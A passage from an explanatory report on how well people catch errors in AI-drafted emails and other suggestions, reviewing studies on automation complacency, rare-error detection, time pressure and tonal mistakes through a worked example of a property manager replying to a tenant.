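Beck and colleagues stress that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure themselves. This matters for email because a reviewer of a draft is always in that position. If Helen finds an error, she has to fix the message, ask for another draft or write her own.

The effect was small, and the researchers call it "a weak tendency" in their results, although their 2025 abstract sounds more alarmed. Accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher when people had to type the figure, because false alarms fell as misses rose. With four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, a two-point gain in accuracy alongside more misses means that false alarms fell by at least about five points. (After adjustment for people's characteristics, the gain in accuracy disappeared, but the fall in false alarms remained.)

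Beck and colleagues think people were avoiding the extra work, as survey respondents do when they learn that answering "yes" brings more questions. That explains both changes. But having to type the figure may also help. A participant who doubts a correct figure has to look for the right one, finds the same number in the table, and withdraws the objection. This would reduce false alarms without causing any misses, so part of the change may have been an improvement.

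The effort needed to correct an error varies more in email than it did in the experiment. Changing "Wednesday 14" to "Thursday 15" takes a few keystrokes, whereas answering Martin's question about his sister means making a decision and writing a sentence. If the effect carries over to email, people should let more omissions through than wrong dates, even when they notice both.

### People who liked AI missed more errors

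The other main finding is that attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The half with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. The 1,554 people who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the half with more favourable views.

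The study didn't randomly assign these attitudes, so sceptics may have done better for another reason, such as being more careful. They also benefited because the AI was usually wrong. In the last seven tables, a person who marked every suggestion as incorrect would score 57%, and one who accepted everything would score 43%. If only two suggestions in a hundred were wrong, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms, and enthusiasts might well be more accurate overall. But enthusiasts would still miss more of the errors, and missed errors are what matter to the recipient.

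Participants aged 35 or over also missed fewer errors than younger ones. This fits Atlassian's claim that polish misled its younger reviewers more, although there was little evidence for that claim.

### From a table to a paragraph

The kind of error affected detection far more than anything the researchers varied. People caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope, but 31% of errors they could catch only by applying the on-screen rules about what counts as a valid figure. In one table, only 21% of people accepted a correct suggestion that was hard to justify without understanding two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

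Helen's wrong date most resembles a figure from the wrong year, since it is a believable value that belongs somewhere else. But the participants had an easier job than she does in several ways:

- Each screen contained one claim, and a question about exactly that claim. A draft contains several, and Helen has to decide which ones need checking.
- The evidence was directly below the claim. Her calendar is in another window.
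- Participants had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" to continue, whereas Helen can send a draft without considering the date at all.

On the other hand, the reviewers knew nothing about the companies, while Helen may remember when the engineer is coming. If she doesn't, 77% is probably too high an estimate for her.

Each suggested figure in this task either matched the table entry or didn't, so the suggestions couldn't omit anything, strike the wrong tone, or be true but too vague. A drafted message can do all three. For example, "the inspection has moved to the following week" can be true and still leave Martin without the date he needs. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about how people check names, dates and prices in a draft, but weak evidence about how they review the rest of the message.

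### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Attitudes to AI should matter less if reviewers think a person did the work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI system had. The simulation with physicians lacked this comparison, but this study concerns a mark rather than a drafted message.

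The mark of 5 was always wrong, and a checklist made this easy to see by showing which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw a checklist with four right answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the 5 too harsh, while others saw one with a single right answer, which made the fair mark 2 and the 5 too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

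| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The headline result is that the distance was 22% larger when the harsh mark came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. This figure is the adjusted difference, 0.30, divided by the average distance for a colleague's mark, 1.386. The adjustment accounts for factors such as the teachers' subject, county and age. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20, or 14%.

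The 22% is the increase in the average distance between teachers' marks and the correct mark of 8, not a fall in the share of the AI's marks that they corrected. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a substantial fall in the likelihood of correction, but the distance could have grown because more teachers left the 5 alone or because many raised it a little less. If the whole difference of 0.30 came from teachers leaving the 5 alone, about one in ten did so who would otherwise have given the full 8.

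When the harsh mark carried a colleague's name, teachers' marks were still 1.4 points from the fair one on average. The AI label accounts for less than a fifth of the total distance from the fair mark in the AI group. So most of the failure to correct had nothing to do with AI, and a firm's staff might also miss Helen's wrong date if a colleague had drafted the email.

For lenient marks, the difference was not significant, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both groups together is better evidence that it matters whether a mark is harsh or lenient, because it found that the AI label had a significantly larger effect on harsh marks. By analogy, Helen might be less likely to question an email draft that wrongly refuses a tenant's request than one that wrongly agrees to it.

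The researchers' explanation is that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. The researchers report that teachers rated human markers as more able than AI ones in both scenarios, yet they attribute much of the effect in the harsh scenario to the AI label raising perceived ability. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have been justifying those marks.

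Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Beck and colleagues found that sceptics were more vigilant. Both results can be true, because teachers as a group may accept harsh AI grades even if the most sceptical teachers are the least likely to do so.

### Trust learned from a steady record

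Each teacher saw one mark, so that experiment can only show the effect of beliefs the teachers already had. The classic evidence on trust that builds up with use is a flight simulation study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. They also had to notice when the system missed one.

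The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the automation's failures than people with variable reliability.

This experiment is better evidence that people stop checking a system whose behaviour never changes than that good automation makes people complacent, though it is often taken to show the latter. It doesn't isolate the effect of a good record, because the constant group also included people whose automation was constantly poor. The result is still a reason to worry about Helen, because an email assistant that gets nearly everything right every week is also constant.

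The effect also disappeared when watching the automation was the only task. People then noticed its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. That may help explain why early accuracy made no difference to Beck's participants, who had nothing else to do. Helen reads drafts between phone calls and building visits, so her situation is more like that of the people who were also flying the plane. But her drafts are still there when she turns to them, whereas a simulated malfunction happens while the operator is looking at something else.

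According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome this.

### Errors become easier to miss when they are rare

A better drafter also makes errors rarer, which can lower detection even if the reviewer's trust stays the same. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) showed this effect with email in *Hacking The Human*. Their participants did simulated clerical work involving sensitive personal information, with 300 email interactions. Attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the messages (60, 15 or 3).

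An attack was significantly more likely to succeed when only 1% of messages were attacks. Each time attacks became rarer by the same factor, accuracy fell by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox" because software that filters out most attacks leaves people worse at stopping the ones that get through.

Trust in the author can't explain this, since a good record wouldn't make people trust a fraudster. But, as with the phishing role play, the effect may be larger or smaller for people's own drafts.

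The same thing happens to experts in their ordinary work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans together and missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed in normal screening. The scans were the same, so the cancers can't have been harder to see in ordinary work. Like the people who knew they were looking for phishing, the radiologists knew that the second reading was a study, which may explain part of the difference.

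This can happen even when errors are more common than cancers. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people comparing faces with identity cards, participants made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of cases. In the simulation with physicians, 22% of the drafts were faulty, so the physicians may have missed more of the errors because faulty drafts were the rarer kind.

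Much of the effect is a change in criterion, the level of suspicion at which a reviewer objects. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets become less willing to report one, so they find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms, and decide faster that nothing is there. Suppose Joan catches 70% of faulty drafts and objects to 10% of correct ones. If she became more willing to let drafts pass but could still tell good from bad equally well, she might catch 50% and object to 3.5%. She would probably feel she was doing a better job, since she would waste far less time on correct drafts.

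When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects, so they gather less information as well as being less willing to object. For Helen, the equivalent is no longer opening her calendar. Reading the draft more strictly wouldn't then help her check the date.

Beck and colleagues couldn't have found an effect of rarity, because most of the suggestions they counted were wrong.

### When does a better drafter stop helping?

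In the earlier example, 20% of drafts contained an error, and halving that share did not reduce the number of errors reaching recipients because detection fell from 70% to 40%. A smaller fall in detection cancels only part of the benefit. If Helen's firm sends 1,000 emails a month, 60 go out with an error under the old assistant. With the better one, 30 do if detection stays at 70%, 40 if it falls to 60%, and 50 if it falls to 50%. If detection falls below 40%, the firm's customers receive more errors than they did with the old assistant.

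In general, if errors fall to a fraction r of their old number and detection was H, the number sent stays the same when the new detection rate is:

H′ = 1 − (1 − H) / r

If a drafter halves the errors, r is 0.5, and the break-even point is where the miss rate doubles. This depends heavily on how good the reviewers were to begin with.

| Detection rate with the old drafter | Faulty emails sent per 1,000 | Break-even detection rate with the new drafter |
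|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 80% |
| 70% | 60 | 40% |
| 50% | 100 | 0% |
| 33% | 134 | None, since at most 100 can go out |

If reviewers already catch most errors, a small drop in their catch rate can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate drafter. Suppose the drafter makes half as many errors. A team that used to catch 90% of them would let through as many as before if its catch rate fell to 80%. The physicians in the simulation caught about a third, so with the same improvement, fewer errors would reach patients even if the physicians stopped reading the drafts.

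The miss rate can more than double when targets become rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening experiment in which it rose four-fold when targets fell from 50% of the bags to 1%. Because there were 50 times fewer targets, the number that people missed still fell by more than 90%. Sawyer and Hancock's result is similar in this respect. Attacks were 20 times rarer at the 1% rate than at the 20% rate, so for as many to succeed in total, each would have to be 20 times as likely to succeed. That is possible only if no more than 5% succeeded at the higher rate.

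If the miss rate in the baggage experiment rose evenly as targets became rarer, it grew by about 28% each time the number of targets halved. The same increase at Helen's firm would raise the miss rate from 30% to 38%, so the better assistant would cut the number of faulty emails from 60 to 38 instead of to 30. The firm would lose about a quarter of the benefit. This is only a rough guide, because finding a knife in an X-ray image is not much like reading an email, and the calculation leaves out any extra trust in the better assistant. Still, it suggests that rarer errors alone are unlikely to cancel the benefit of a better assistant, except perhaps for a team that was already catching nearly everything.

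A firm that measures its detection rate before and after the switch could also see the rate fall even if its staff are just as careful. Suppose a drafter makes equal numbers of four kinds of error: swapped digits, wrong years, wrong scopes and broken rules. At the rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch about 67% of them. If a better drafter stops swapping digits and getting years wrong, it makes half as many errors, but those that remain are harder to catch on average, so the detection rate falls to 54%. The number of errors that reviewers miss still falls by about 30%. To find out whether staff had become less careful, the firm would have to plant the same errors in drafts from both systems.

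## Reviewing in a hurry

The same reviewer may well catch fewer errors on a busy day, but these calculations assume that the detection rate depends only on the reviewer and the drafts. The most direct evidence on haste comes from two online experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for each sick alien, often with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

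### Sixty seconds per alien

Each screen listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, tranquillisers were right for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. The alien had the first three symptoms, and another rule said that its brain fog caused low blood pressure. Vitamins would also have worked, but that answer earned half marks because it used fewer of the symptoms.

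The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, each with a short reason. The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was second-best or wrong.

In the larger experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one that counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second timer turned red at zero, but people could carry on. The others saw no timers.

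| When the AI's advice appeared | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers | Flawed advice followed, no timers | Flawed advice followed, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| With the puzzle | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's own first answer | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |
| A random mix of these | 76 s | 54 s | 50% | 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timers led people to follow flawed advice more often, by 18 percentage points. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible range is roughly 7 to 29 points. The other changes, including the fall in the mixed group, were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that haste makes people accept bad advice comes from one way of presenting the advice.

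That is also the closest match to draft review, since the reviewer usually sees a draft before deciding what to write. But about half of the flawed advice was for a medicine that worked, so 59% isn't a miss rate for outright errors.

People in a hurry still scored higher with the AI's advice than without it. The timers cut the average score from 66% to 51% for people who had no advice, but only from 77% to 74% for those who saw it with the puzzle. So some people who followed flawed advice in a hurry would probably have made a mistake anyway. Average quality can also hide how much more bad advice people accept in a hurry, because the good advice makes up for it.

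Over 100 puzzles, the timers saved nearly an hour for people who saw the advice at the start, but led them to accept about seven more flawed recommendations. The number of extra mistakes depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of email drafts had an error and hurrying raised the miss rate by the same 18 percentage points, about one more faulty email in every 100 would go out.

### People who had hurried kept hurrying

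In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Those who saw the advice with the puzzle followed flawed advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. One reason may be that people kept up the faster pace after the timers were gone, so the blocks without timers didn't show how they worked when relaxed. If the same happens with email, Helen may skim her drafts on a quiet afternoon because she had to rush through them in the morning.

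Swaroop and colleagues also divided the people who had AI advice into two equal groups by how often they followed flawed advice. They call the half who followed it more often "overreliers". People mostly stayed in the same group from the first half of the session to the second, and overreliers answered faster. Personality tests at the start didn't significantly predict which group someone would be in.

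People who relied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. Under time pressure, people who overrelied on the AI also beat those without it, but they did no better than the AI alone, so their own judgement added little. The link between lower reliance and higher scores is partly true by definition, since anyone who rejects more flawed advice will tend to score higher. To reduce this problem, the researchers sorted people by how much they relied on the AI in the first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten. The pattern was mostly the same.

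Coworkers given the same deadline may therefore do quite different amounts of checking. On hard timed puzzles, overreliers in the mixed group scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it, although that comparison included only about two dozen people.

### Hurried people keep the answer they already have

Haste can also make people follow an AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants solved spatial problems and estimated counts, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. The effect of having less time for the first answer varied by task, but participants who had less time to consider the AI's suggestion were less likely to follow it. Swaroop's participants, by contrast, followed more of the flawed advice when hurried.

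Both results make sense if people start from the first answer they have and adjust it only with effort, which psychologists call anchoring. People in a hurry would then stop adjusting sooner. Cao's participants already had their own answer, so they kept it. In Swaroop's experiment, people who saw the advice with the puzzle started from the AI's answer. The explanation doesn't fully fit, because people in that experiment who answered before seeing the advice followed flawed advice slightly more often with timers. But they had less time for both steps, so the effects of rushing each step may have mixed.

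Helen will usually start from the draft. But if she has already decided what to tell Martin, being in a hurry might make her stick to her decision instead.

### Does more time help?

These are decision tasks, in which people choose an answer. No published study seems to have compared reviewers of AI-written prose under different time limits. The residents who edited hospital summaries all had three minutes per summary, so their results can't show how haste affected their editing.

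Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran the closest experiment with text, reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to make a decision about a civic issue and justify it in an essay. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

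With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but hardly helped those who began with the chatbot. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, so people probably wouldn't have noticed the problem.

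This makes it doubtful that giving reviewers more time would be enough. Helen could spend an extra minute improving the draft's wording and never reread Martin's email. Still, the experiment is only indirect evidence about review, because the participants were writing essays and nobody planted errors for them to find.

### What a hurried reader leaves out

Someone who skims reads some of the words and fills in the rest from context. That is usually enough to learn that a boiler inspection has moved to next week, but it may not be enough to notice a missing "not" or to read a number like "14" carefully. Skimmers also miss misspellings in words their eyes never land on, but looking for misspellings takes no separate step, so even a quick read will find some.

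A source check is a separate step from reading the draft, and rough arithmetic shows why it is so tempting to skip. The draft to Martin has 31 words. At the 233 milliseconds per word that Cekini and colleagues predict for AI-written news articles, Helen would read it in about seven seconds. Suppose she needs another 14 seconds to reread Martin's email and 15 to find the booking in her calendar, for a total of 36 seconds. Reading the draft twice as fast would save her less than four seconds, while skipping the calendar would save 15. The draft would look the same whether or not she had checked the calendar.

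Rereading Martin's email is also a separate step, so Helen may miss omissions for the same reason. She could miss the tonal error for a different reason. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which the stress of time pressure left people less vigilant, with less working memory, and less likely to use available information. Helen could know that Martin's father has died and still not think of it as she reads "Have a fantastic week!"

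A reviewer in a hurry can still check a draft against its source. With 20 seconds, Helen could skim the pleasantries and spend the rest of the time checking the date. That would be better than reading every word with equal care, but she would have to decide in advance which statements matter. The experiments on time pressure don't show whether people reviewing a draft do this.

### How long clinicians spend on drafts

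Hospitals have good records of how long staff spend on messages because the software logs each click. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* used these logs from UC San Diego Health to time 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get AI drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who got none.

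Reading time ran from opening the patient's message to clicking a button to start a reply, and reply time from that click to sending.

| Measure | Estimated change with drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Reply time | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

The fall in reply time could easily be due to chance. The increase in reading time was real but small, since the physicians' median reading time before they had drafts was about 26 seconds. Any saving in reply time would have been about as small, so the two would roughly cancel out.

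The researchers suggest that physicians may have spent the extra reading time checking drafts for invented statements, or may simply have had two texts to read. An extra five or six seconds isn't enough for much checking. Just reading the 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain would take about 24 seconds at the pace Helen reads hers. But the five or six seconds is an average over all replies, including those to messages that had no draft. Physicians could also check a draft after clicking "Start with Draft", and the log would record that as reply time. One physician liked the drafts but worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

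At NYU Langone Health, staff replied to patients faster when they used an AI draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time when they saw one. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft, about 7% less than the 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch.

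The two hospitals' results are compatible because the researchers compared different things. In San Diego, they compared physicians who had access to drafts, whether or not they used them, with physicians who had no access. At NYU, they compared replies that started from a draft with replies that didn't, and staff chose when to use a draft. If staff used drafts mainly for simple questions, those replies would have been quicker even without drafts.

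The NYU comparison also doesn't account for the time people spend reading drafts they reject. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the researchers estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. When someone reads a draft and then writes their own reply, the time spent on the draft makes writing from scratch look slower and drafts look better by comparison.

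Suppose each used draft really saves 24 seconds. People used about one draft in five, so the average saving is under five seconds per message. That saving disappears if they spend more than six seconds looking at each unused draft. This may be why the San Diego physicians, whose times included the unused drafts, showed no clear time saving.

Another hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), found the same trade-off outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians chose to start from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft used 86% of it on average. They finished writing sooner than people who started with a blank reply or deleted nearly all of the draft, but they spent longer reading before they started, so the total time was about the same.

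### Why a time saving can't show whether anyone checked

Suppose Helen takes three minutes to answer an email herself and two minutes with an AI draft. She may have saved a minute of typing and checked the date as carefully as usual, or saved half a minute of typing and skipped a half-minute check of the date. The log would show two minutes in both cases, and also if she spent one of those minutes on a phone call.

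Taking longer doesn't prove that reviewers are checking either, since the office workers spent more time on the polished proposal but found fewer flaws in it. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues in which people spent extra time on cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but were still less accurate on those than on other cases. They may have sensed a problem but failed to correct it.

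The San Diego hospital's software time-stamps actions in the health record, so its logs might show whether a physician opened a patient's test results before replying about them. A firm could also record whether Helen opened her calendar while the draft was on the screen. That would be better evidence than the total time that she had checked the source, although she might remember the date without looking, or open the calendar and misread it.

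## Tone in drafted messages

Helen can check the inspection date in her calendar, but she has to remember that Martin's father has died to notice that "Have a fantastic week!" is the wrong tone for a message to him.

No published experiment seems to have given people AI drafts whose tone was wrong for the reader and counted how often they noticed, so the evidence on how well people review tone is indirect. *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) had people write workplace messages with AI suggestions in either a hesitant or a self-assured style. Fewer people felt they had a lot of control over the final message when the suggestions were self-assured (about 60% of the men, for example, compared with 73% when they were hesitant), a difference that was only just statistically significant. The style evidently affected people's sense of control,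 but this doesn't show whether they would notice a tone that was wrong for the reader.

### Senders overestimate how well their tone comes across

People are poor judges of how an email will sound to its reader, even when they chose the tone themselves. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) showed this in five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail*. In the best-known one, participants gave a partner short statements, some serious and others sarcastic, either by email or by voice, and predicted how often the partner would recognise the intended tone. Both groups expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time. The listeners were right about 73% of the time, and the email readers about 56%.

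A partner who guessed between the two answers every time would score 50%. If partners either recognised the tone or guessed, a score of 56% means they recognised it in only 12% of the statements and guessed correctly on half of the other 88%. On the same assumption, the senders expected their partners to recognise the tone in more than half of them.

Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of detaching oneself from one's own perspective. Someone who means a sentence sarcastically hears the sarcasm when rereading it, but the recipient has only the words. Rereading the email doesn't help the sender much, because the sentence sounds the same to them every time.

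Two of the experiments tested this explanation. In one, senders who had to read their statements aloud in the wrong tone became less overconfident. In the other, some participants watched a video of the jokes being performed, while others only read them. Those who watched the video expected the people they emailed to find the jokes funnier, although the recipients would see only the text.

Knowing the reader well may not help either. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues propose in *The closeness-communication bias* (2010) that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate. If they are right, Helen could be more overconfident with a tenant she has known for years than with a new one.

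### Does this apply to words the sender didn't write?

The joke experiment is the best reason to think that this carries over to AI drafts, at least partly. The senders hadn't written the jokes, but the voice they had heard still affected how they expected the text to come across. Helen could likewise imagine a voice as she reads an AI draft. If she is glad to have sorted out the boiler, she may hear "No problem at all!" as friendly, while Martin may find it offhand.

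However, someone who opens a draft before deciding what to say has no intended tone in mind yet, so they read more like an outsider and might notice a coldness that someone who had written the same words would miss. Nobody seems to have tested which of these effects is stronger with AI drafts.

A bigger difference between the experiments and Helen's draft is that email readers in the sarcasm experiment often couldn't tell which tone the sender meant, whereas Martin will easily recognise "Have a fantastic week!" as cheerful, which is the wrong tone for him. The experiment is better evidence about ambiguous lines, such as "I did send you the date last week", which Helen might read as a reminder and Martin as a reproach. Egocentrism could also stop Helen from thinking about what sort of week Martin is having, but the sarcasm experiment didn't measure that.

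### Suggested replies that people found inappropriate

Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can’t Reply with That*, studied replies whose tone doesn't suit the message. They wrote 132 short emails and paired each with a reply that was awkward in one of seven ways. Of the replies, 84% were unchanged or slightly edited suggestions that a large email provider was using in 2019. The researchers asked 259 people, recruited online in North America, to rate the replies, say whether they would send them as written, and suggest improvements. They also varied the email's apparent sender, who could be a supervisor, coworker, mentor, friend, parent or sibling.

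| Fault | Example | Ratings | Typical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clashes with the news | "That's too bad" to someone in good health | The least appropriate of all | Add "sorry", remove negative words |
| Impolite | "No" to someone asking if you'll be around | Low | Add about seven words, often including "sorry" |
| Confusing | "You are very special" to someone sending documents | Low | Add about four words |
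| Unprofessional | "Yup" to a request to resend an email | Low for professionalism, otherwise neutral or better | Remove slang |
| Too positive | "You are fantastic!" to someone promising attachments | Fairly high | Tone it down |
| Assumes gender | "Let me know what he says", about an unnamed doctor | Fairly high | Use neutral wording |
| Tied to a culture | "I am down for that", about coffee | Fairly high | Replace slang or religious phrases |

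The researchers picked every reply for being awkward, but the judges would have sent 36% to 40% of them unchanged, depending on the recipient. Some of the replies weren't clearly wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the judges missed an error. For example, plenty of people would say they were "down for" coffee.

The judges also suggested changes to 70% of the replies. That share and the share they would have sent unchanged add up to more than 100%, so in at least one case in twenty, a judge suggested changes to a reply they would have sent as it was. Judges also gave good ratings to replies that assumed someone's gender, but when asked for improvements, many changed "he" or "she" to neutral wording, and more than 80 of their explanations expressed concern about the assumption. An email program doesn't prompt Helen to improve a draft, so she may send wording that she would have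 changed if prompted.

Judges were also least willing to send the same replies unchanged to supervisors and mentors, and most willing to send them to parents and siblings. The gap was only four percentage points, but the relationship was just a label at the top of an invented email, and it could well matter more with a real boss.

These judges had an easier task than Helen. Everything they needed was in an email of a sentence or two and a very short reply, and the questions drew their attention to tone. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less sensitive to tone when they are actually emailing.

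These corrections may not be typical of current drafts either. Judges were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them, largely because the suggestions were so curt. A modern assistant writes a whole message with a greeting and a sign-off, so people correcting its tone may more often need to cut words.

### Why over-positive replies get through

The judges were comparatively willing to send over-positive replies, and email and messaging software has often suggested positive ones. Robertson and colleagues cite a small study of Google's messaging app Allo, in which 43.8% of suggested replies were positive and 3.95% were negative. Their analysis of clicks in Outlook found that users preferred short, positive and polite replies. A system that picks suggestions by how often people click on them would therefore tend to keep suggesting positive replies.

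A positive slant isn't necessarily a fault, since people generally use more positive words than negative ones, and most requests about meetings and documents deserve a friendly yes. It matters more when a warm reply also makes a claim or a promise. Robertson and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether their talk was okay and gets the suggested reply "Yes, it was perfect", which may be a white lie. Another person, asked to work over the weekend, might click "Yes, absolutely" and commit to doing so.

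The researchers also interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about suggested replies. Only one mentioned that the replies all seemed very positive, and that person didn't mind. But the judges in the experiment usually made the over-positive replies less positive, and one said that "amazing" seemed "a little over the top". People may correct an effusive reply when asked about it, without noticing that their software's suggestions are generally effusive. Helen sees one draft at a time, so she can easily find each cheerful ending acceptable and never notice that all her tenants get one.

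The Allo figures cover short suggestions from software that is now several generations old, so they can't show how often a current assistant is too cheerful.

### How often drafts mishandle emotion

The best count for full-length drafts comes from medicine. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two primary care physicians assessed 201 AI-drafted replies to real messages from patients at an Ohio hospital system. They judged that 17 drafts (8.5%) handled emotion badly and 9 (4.5%) handled it well.

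Both figures are low because the physicians assessed emotion only where it was relevant, and most messages about prescriptions and test results don't call for comfort. The two counts cover at most 26 drafts, or fewer if any draft appears in both. So when the physicians marked anything about emotion, the draft had handled it badly at least 65% of the time.

The typical fault was a missing or inadequate acknowledgement. In one case, a patient described how a long-standing condition affected them emotionally, and the reply didn't mention this. So a tonal error can also be an omission. If Helen deleted "Have a fantastic week!", her email would no longer be jarring, but it would still offer Martin no sympathy.

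The drafts did much better at general courtesy. On building rapport, for example by thanking the patient for an update, the physicians praised 87 drafts and faulted 35. Polite phrases that suit almost anyone are easier to generate than a response to one person's distress. These phrases could make a draft seem warm enough that the reviewer doesn't look for what it lacks, although the physicians' assessments can't show whether this happens.

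The drafts came from GPT-3.5, an old model that had little access to the patients' records, and the hospital had selected the messages for variety. The 8.5% is therefore not an estimate for current assistants. No one tested whether clinicians would have corrected the 17 drafts before sending them, although Chen and colleagues found that clinicians at Stanford used unempathetic drafts less often.

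### Congratulations on the wrong occasion

A draft can also contain a warm response to an event that hasn't happened. *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Daniël Janssen of Utrecht University and his colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite four Dutch business letters. One letter concerned an employee's maternity leave and sick pay. When the researchers asked only for a "reader-focused" version, ChatGPT added a sentence congratulating the employer on the upcoming expansion of its team.

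The sentence treats the baby as a new member of the company's team, which was, if anything, about to shrink for a few months. But it is polite, and each part is plausible, since people congratulate each other on babies and companies like their teams to grow. A reviewer checking for rudeness would miss the mistake. To see it, the reviewer has to think about who will read the letter and what has happened to them.

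The instruction seems to have made a difference. When the researchers asked for text at an intermediate reading level instead of "reader-focused" text, ChatGPT simplified the letters without changing their meaning. Perhaps "reader-focused" led ChatGPT to add something personal when it had very little information about the reader. Someone who tells an email assistant to "make this friendlier" may run the same risk.

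Three professional editors rewrote the same letters without introducing any factual errors. The researchers didn't ask them to check ChatGPT's versions, so we don't know whether they would have caught the mistaken congratulations. The experiment used only four letters and one attempt per instruction, so it also can't show how common such mistakes are.

### How recipients judge the sender

If Helen sends the cheerful ending, Martin may think less of her. There is little direct evidence on how much a tonal error like this harms the sender, but researchers have studied what people think of someone who uses AI to write a message.

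Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 American professionals about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Each participant considered one version, in which either they or their supervisor had sent the email and AI had done anything from light editing to most of the writing. When AI had helped only a little, 93% agreed that the supervisor was the author. When AI had written most of the message and participants couldn't see the supervisor's instructions to it, 25% agreed.

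Heavy use of AI also made supervisors seem less sincere. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% of participants considered a supervisor sincere when AI help was low, compared with 40% to 52% when it was high. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

People rated their own use of AI about the same whether they had used it a little or a lot, but judged their supervisors more harshly the more the supervisors had used it. This leniency towards themselves could make senders less careful about tone, because a manager who sees AI-generated praise as a harmless convenience won't expect the team to find it insincere. The survey didn't test whether leniency affects how people review drafts.

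The researchers told participants how much AI had contributed, so the study can't support the claim in the university's article that employees can often detect AI-generated content.

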